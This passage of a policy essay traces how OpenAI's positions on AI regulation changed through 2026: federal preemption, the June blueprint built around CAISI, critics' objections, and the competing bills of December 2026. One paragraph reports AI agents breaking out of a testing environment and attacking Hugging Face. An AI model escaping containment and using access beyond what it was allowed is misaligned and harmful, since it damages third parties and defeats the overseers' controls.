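Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes that this account is complete. OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane advised on setting up the network but stresses that he has no current role. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had also told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money. Build American AI does not have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman,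 but even then he was not distinguishing between the two as OpenAI does.

OpenAI had asked for preemption in its own name five months before the super PAC existed, so the donations aren't needed to show that the company wanted it. Another reason the donations are weak evidence of company policy is that employees have also funded the other side. Fearn reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules, and those gifts are not usually read as a sign of what OpenAI wants.

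### Is superintelligence a cover?

The bluntest accusation against OpenAI is that it talks about governing superintelligence to avoid being regulated now. Critics raised it in April 2026, when the company published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper on the economic effects of superintelligence. The paper suggested shorter working weeks, tax changes and a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI's profits. Goldman (2026) collected the reactions for Fortune in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*.

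The phrase "regulatory nihilism" came from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. He argued that changes this large would not happen without a great deal of political work. If OpenAI wasn't going to do that work, he thought, the paper was public relations that gave cover to people who wanted no regulation. He suggested that the industry put its lobbying money behind the paper's agenda instead.

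The other critics were milder. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its ideas on audits and incident reporting, but he complained that Leading the Future was attacking politicians who promoted the same policies. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard most of the proposals in the Senate in 2023 and 2024 and found that the means to carry them out were still missing. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but thought the paper should be taken seriously.

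They were all discussing the April paper, but Leicht's argument also applies to the 2025 recommendation, which likewise paired ambitious plans for later with very little regulation now. The lobbying record partly supports it. OpenAI fought a binding state bill on catastrophic risk, and the federal alternative it set out in March 2025 was voluntary. But Altman had proposed a similar split in May 2023, more than a year before the SB 1047 letter, so OpenAI did not invent it to defeat state laws. OpenAI also volunteered for the European code, which a company trying to avoid all rules would not do. OpenAI's proposals would have left frontier labs with few binding duties in the United States, but the record does not show that this was why the company talked about superintelligence.

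### The case for one national standard

There are also respectable reasons to want a single set of rules, regardless of who is asking for them, and the most common is cost. *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, a newsletter piece that regretted the moratorium's defeat, argues that shifting state rules hamper innovation for little benefit. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told senators that varied state laws favour big technology companies, which can afford to comply, Roll Call (2025) reported. Fortune (2026) carried a warning that a developer's compliance costs, which might include staff, monitoring software and review committees, could become a "moat" around established firms such as OpenAI. But states can deal with much of this problem by exempting small companies, as OpenAI asked California to do.

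Conflicts between state laws would be a stronger reason for federal preemption if there were many of them. Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of state AI laws with incompatible requirements. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI, but he offered no case in which obeying one law meant breaking another. Companies usually follow the strictest rule everywhere. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate hearing at which Altman testified that most sizeable American companies apply practices that comply with European privacy law across the United States because it is more efficient. This makes differing state laws easier to comply with, but it also means that California can end up setting rules for people in Ohio, who have no vote there. That seems a better argument for Congress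 to set the rules than the supposed conflicts.

The best argument for federal rather than state regulation is that some risks cross state lines. A pathogen could spread from one state to another, and a lab trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rules on training affect everyone. OpenAI was right in 2024 that federal agencies are better placed to test for such dangers. The argument is much weaker for hiring tools and deepfakes, where states can reasonably choose different rules. Yet OpenAI complained in the 2025 recommendation about a patchwork of rules for this kind of everyday use.

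The patchwork argument is also an argument for Congress to act, and it offers little guidance on what states should do while they wait. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, pointed out that opponents had also warned of a patchwork when California passed its privacy law in 2018. Congress still had not passed a national privacy law six years later.

Some critics think OpenAI asks for too much government. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, Clyde Wayne Crews Jr., a libertarian policy analyst, criticises the April paper for entangling business with the state through research subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships. He thinks these tend to favour a few dominant firms, and he would rather limit how Washington uses and funds AI. Crews agrees with OpenAI that the federal government should preempt excessive state regulation. But his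 worry about favoured firms also applies to the 2025 recommendation, which would have frontier labs work closely with executive agencies. This worry is similar to Velasco's concern that OpenAI would operate under constraints "it has largely helped define".

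## How did OpenAI's position change in 2026?

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI filled many of the gaps in the 2025 recommendation with *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a nine-page plan for a federal law on frontier models. In the plan, usually called the blueprint, the company reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, using the term loosely for any AI development that AI speeds up. Even so, seven months earlier it had treated self-improving AI as an issue only for the superintelligence case, and it now wanted Congress to legislate on it.

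### The June blueprint

OpenAI started from three state measures on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It argued that the states had worked out a common set of rules, which Congress should now adopt nationally, and called this approach reverse federalism. Under these rules, frontier developers would have to test their models for severe risks, including help with cyberattacks or weapons, loss of human control and progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would publish their safety frameworks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they complied. They would also report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

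Companies that broke these rules would face enforceable consequences. OpenAI also opposed any "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harm, though it had asked for protection from liability in March 2025.

The blueprint gives CAISI the central role. Congress would make it a permanent body with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. But CAISI could only recommend safeguards. The developer would decide whether to release the model, whereas under the licences OpenAI proposed in 2023, a regulator could have blocked the release. The developer would also publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

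A test before public release would miss models that a lab keeps for its own use, which matters if those models are helping to build their successors. OpenAI therefore proposed regular assessments by outside organisations that CAISI would certify. CAISI would develop ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, developers would share their measurements, and the assessors would check them. This partly answers a question OpenAI left open in 2025: how anyone would know that stricter oversight was due. The assessments would give governments information, but no result would oblige anyone to act.

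In return, Congress would override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep authority over subjects such as the protection of young people, electricity and AI education. This request is much narrower than the November 2025 complaint, which covered almost every use of today's AI.

### Objections to the blueprint

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed the blueprint provision by provision, worried that preemption could remove state rules before the federal ones could work. Congress can displace state laws as soon as it passes a statute, but there are no agreed tests for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and no certified assessors. In a policy agenda published the next day, OpenAI (2026) supported preemption "with a comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean a framework that Congress has passed or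 one that is already operating. OpenAI proposed delaying compulsory evaluation until CAISI was ready, and it could have proposed a similar delay for preemption.

The Institute for Security and Technology also found that key terms were undefined. A developer's duties depend on what counts as a "severe risk" or a "critical safety incident", and agreeing on such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The deadline is also a weakness, because an understaffed CAISI would miss it and let models through by default. The institute suggested that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry.

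OpenAI was relying on CAISI, an agency that the administration seemed to be pushing aside. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* said that month that the national cyber director had reportedly asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. A presidential memorandum had also left CAISI off a list of agencies that were to draft national-security tests for AI.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, was more welcoming. He thought the document far exceeded expectations and could be the start of a deal worth considering, but he had five concerns. Fines of a million dollars, and probably even a billion, would be too small to make companies of this size comply. The federal government might not enforce the law, or might enforce it selectively. Congress might water down state rules that were already weak compromises. If it preempted everything to do with frontier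 risk and then never legislated again, states could not fill the gap. Politicians might also decide they had fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI was also very wary of the preemption. Most of these concerns arise because states would certainly give up their powers, while the federal safeguards would depend on later funding and political will.

CAISI's lack of power to block a release bothered Mowshowitz less. He expected that if a test result was alarming enough, the security agencies would step in whether or not a statute let them, and the labs would cooperate. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the arrangement because he thought testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified methods, would not turn into a licensing regime. Ball saw that danger in Trump's new executive order, which classified the process. By September, Ball was OpenAI's head of strategic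 futures, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If Mowshowitz is right, a government without formal power to block releases would still step in after an alarming test, but with no rules about when it may do so.

Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic proposed a different regime, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed safety tests. Transformer reported that Anthropic's framework also included compulsory third-party testing and narrow preemption of state laws. Both companies therefore wanted compulsory tests and some preemption, but only Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block or reverse deployment after a failed test. The contrast was less clear by October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim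 (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### From June to September

OpenAI returned to the international half of its 2023 plan on 8 June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). The proposal is more limited than the inspectorate OpenAI wanted in 2023. The post also still compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, a textbook example of a normal technology,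 even though it predicted that AI doing AI research would soon determine the pace of progress.

In mid-July, OpenAI was still trying to limit what states did. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, advised states to require only published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that anything more risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules, and thought states should leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts. He said OpenAI saw the Obernolte-Trahan draft as a productive step with many provisions worth supporting. He also pointed to Altman's idea of a US-led international forum that would set standards and give access to the technology to countries and companies that followed them. The forum would rely more on the threat of losing access than on inspections to enforce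 its rules.

Events over the summer made the subject more urgent. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training in response, then began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

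Pressure also came from inside the labs, where more than 1,200 employees signed a statement in late July asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Pachocki among them. In early September, Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. According to Kahn, Pachocki also wanted the labs' own safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

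In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, posted on 9 September, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory, capability-based rules before it adjourned. The rules would apply to a handful of well-resourced labs, with obligations "proportionate to capabilities and risks". The wording is close to that of 2025, but OpenAI now wanted binding rules for existing models. Lehane also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Companies would have to warn another organisation promptly if a model got past that organisation's security during testing and reached protected systems or data. The Hugging Face attack closely fits this description. Stanciuc lists compulsory alignment checks before deployment among the requests to Congress, but Lehane's post describes such a check only as one OpenAI had introduced for Astra before wider use inside the company.

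Lehane endorsed four California bills in the same post:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.
- SB 1119 would protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards, as a safeguard against biological weapons.

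Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of the "recent jump in capabilities", but he didn't say which ones. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement came too late to win votes there. Lehane wrote that they were on their way to Governor Newsom, but Stanciuc reported that Newsom had signed two of them the day before the post, which would leave only two for OpenAI to influence. SB 813 goes beyond the three elements that Lehane had recommended to states in July. He still preferred federal rules for technical assessments but thought California could start while Congress did nothing. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI had changed course on a California bill before, when it pushed to toughen SB 53 after first opposing it.

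Congress was moving slowly. Eight days after Lehane's appeal, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

### Limits on superintelligence

In November, OpenAI considered where a limit might be set. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use the figures to inform shared safety standards. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

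Pachocki thinks that modern AI gets most of its abilities from learning to predict a very large body of text, so a model that predicts better should be more intelligent. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company and called perplexity a good candidate for one measure of intelligence. He also quoted a commenter from METR, a group that tests AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for pacing development but thought it much better than computing power, since labs keep getting more out of the same hardware. Altman had raised the same problem with computing power at the 2023 Senate hearing.

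Altman and Brockman built on the idea on 30 November by proposing that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI presented this as a starting point for shared safety standards. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

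These gaps are almost the same as those in the 2025 recommendation. The proposal also relies on labs to bind themselves, so it is closer to OpenAI's 2025 request for shared safety principles than to public oversight. But it goes further than anything in the blueprint, because a lab that couldn't show adequate safeguards would have to stop.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore respect a limit on loss and still build a much more dangerous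 model by putting more effort into the later stage. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, so this problem applies mainly to using loss alone.

### Principle or pressure?

OpenAI can argue that its 2026 position followed from its 2025 recommendation that oversight should match capabilities, because capabilities had risen. Lehane gave roughly this reason for supporting the California bills. The company had already named self-improving AI as a subject for closer government involvement, and it continued to spare small developers. But the 2025 recommendation set no threshold, so almost any later tightening would count as applying it.

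OpenAI also changed its proposed remedy. In 2025, it doubted that typical regulation could do much about superintelligence and looked to executive branches instead. The duties in the blueprint, which include audits, public reports and whistleblower protection, are typical regulation, and OpenAI wanted Congress to enact them. If OpenAI was still applying its 2025 principle, it had abandoned the reasoning it originally gave alongside it.

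State laws probably influenced the June blueprint more than AI capabilities did. Congress had twice failed to preempt state AI laws, and three large states were converging on similar rules. OpenAI would have to follow those rules anyway, so it gave up little by proposing them as a national standard. The proposal also gave it a new way to seek the preemption it had wanted since March 2025. The Hugging Face attack came too late to influence the blueprint, but it helps explain the tougher requests in September.

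The role of public concern is less clear. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter to the Senate dated 16 September. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and AI safety groups were among the signatories, who asked for binding government standards and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The letter came a week after Lehane's post, so it can't have prompted the post, but it shows that demand for binding rules had spread well beyond AI specialists.

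Capabilities and incidents are also hard to separate, since agents breaking into another company is both an incident and evidence of what they can do. Some of the pressure came from within OpenAI, whose chief scientist was calling for mandatory rules. OpenAI kept parts of its 2025 position, including its support for one national standard and light treatment of small developers. Its biggest change concerned frontier labs. In 2025 it wanted them to agree on safety principles among themselves, but by 2026 it wanted federal law to impose duties on them.

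### The bills of December 2026

By December, lawmakers had gone further than the blueprint. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Who tests the models | Power over release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | CAISI, with certified outside assessors | None; CAISI recommends safeguards | Overrides those on the same frontier risks |
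| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger ones in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release | Leaves stronger ones in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release | Leaves stronger ones in force |

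Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would cover models that labs use only internally, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which could effectively stop fully automated AI research. It was also the only one with a Republican backer. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The executive branch was moving faster. The White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

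They report no OpenAI position on the three bills. The best guide to its view is Lehane's September statement that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if OpenAI would have designed it differently. All three bills would arguably do so. But each includes a power to block releases, which OpenAI argued against in June, and none offers the preemption it asked for in return. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth come closest to what Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November, but a government agency could impose them on a lab without its agreement.
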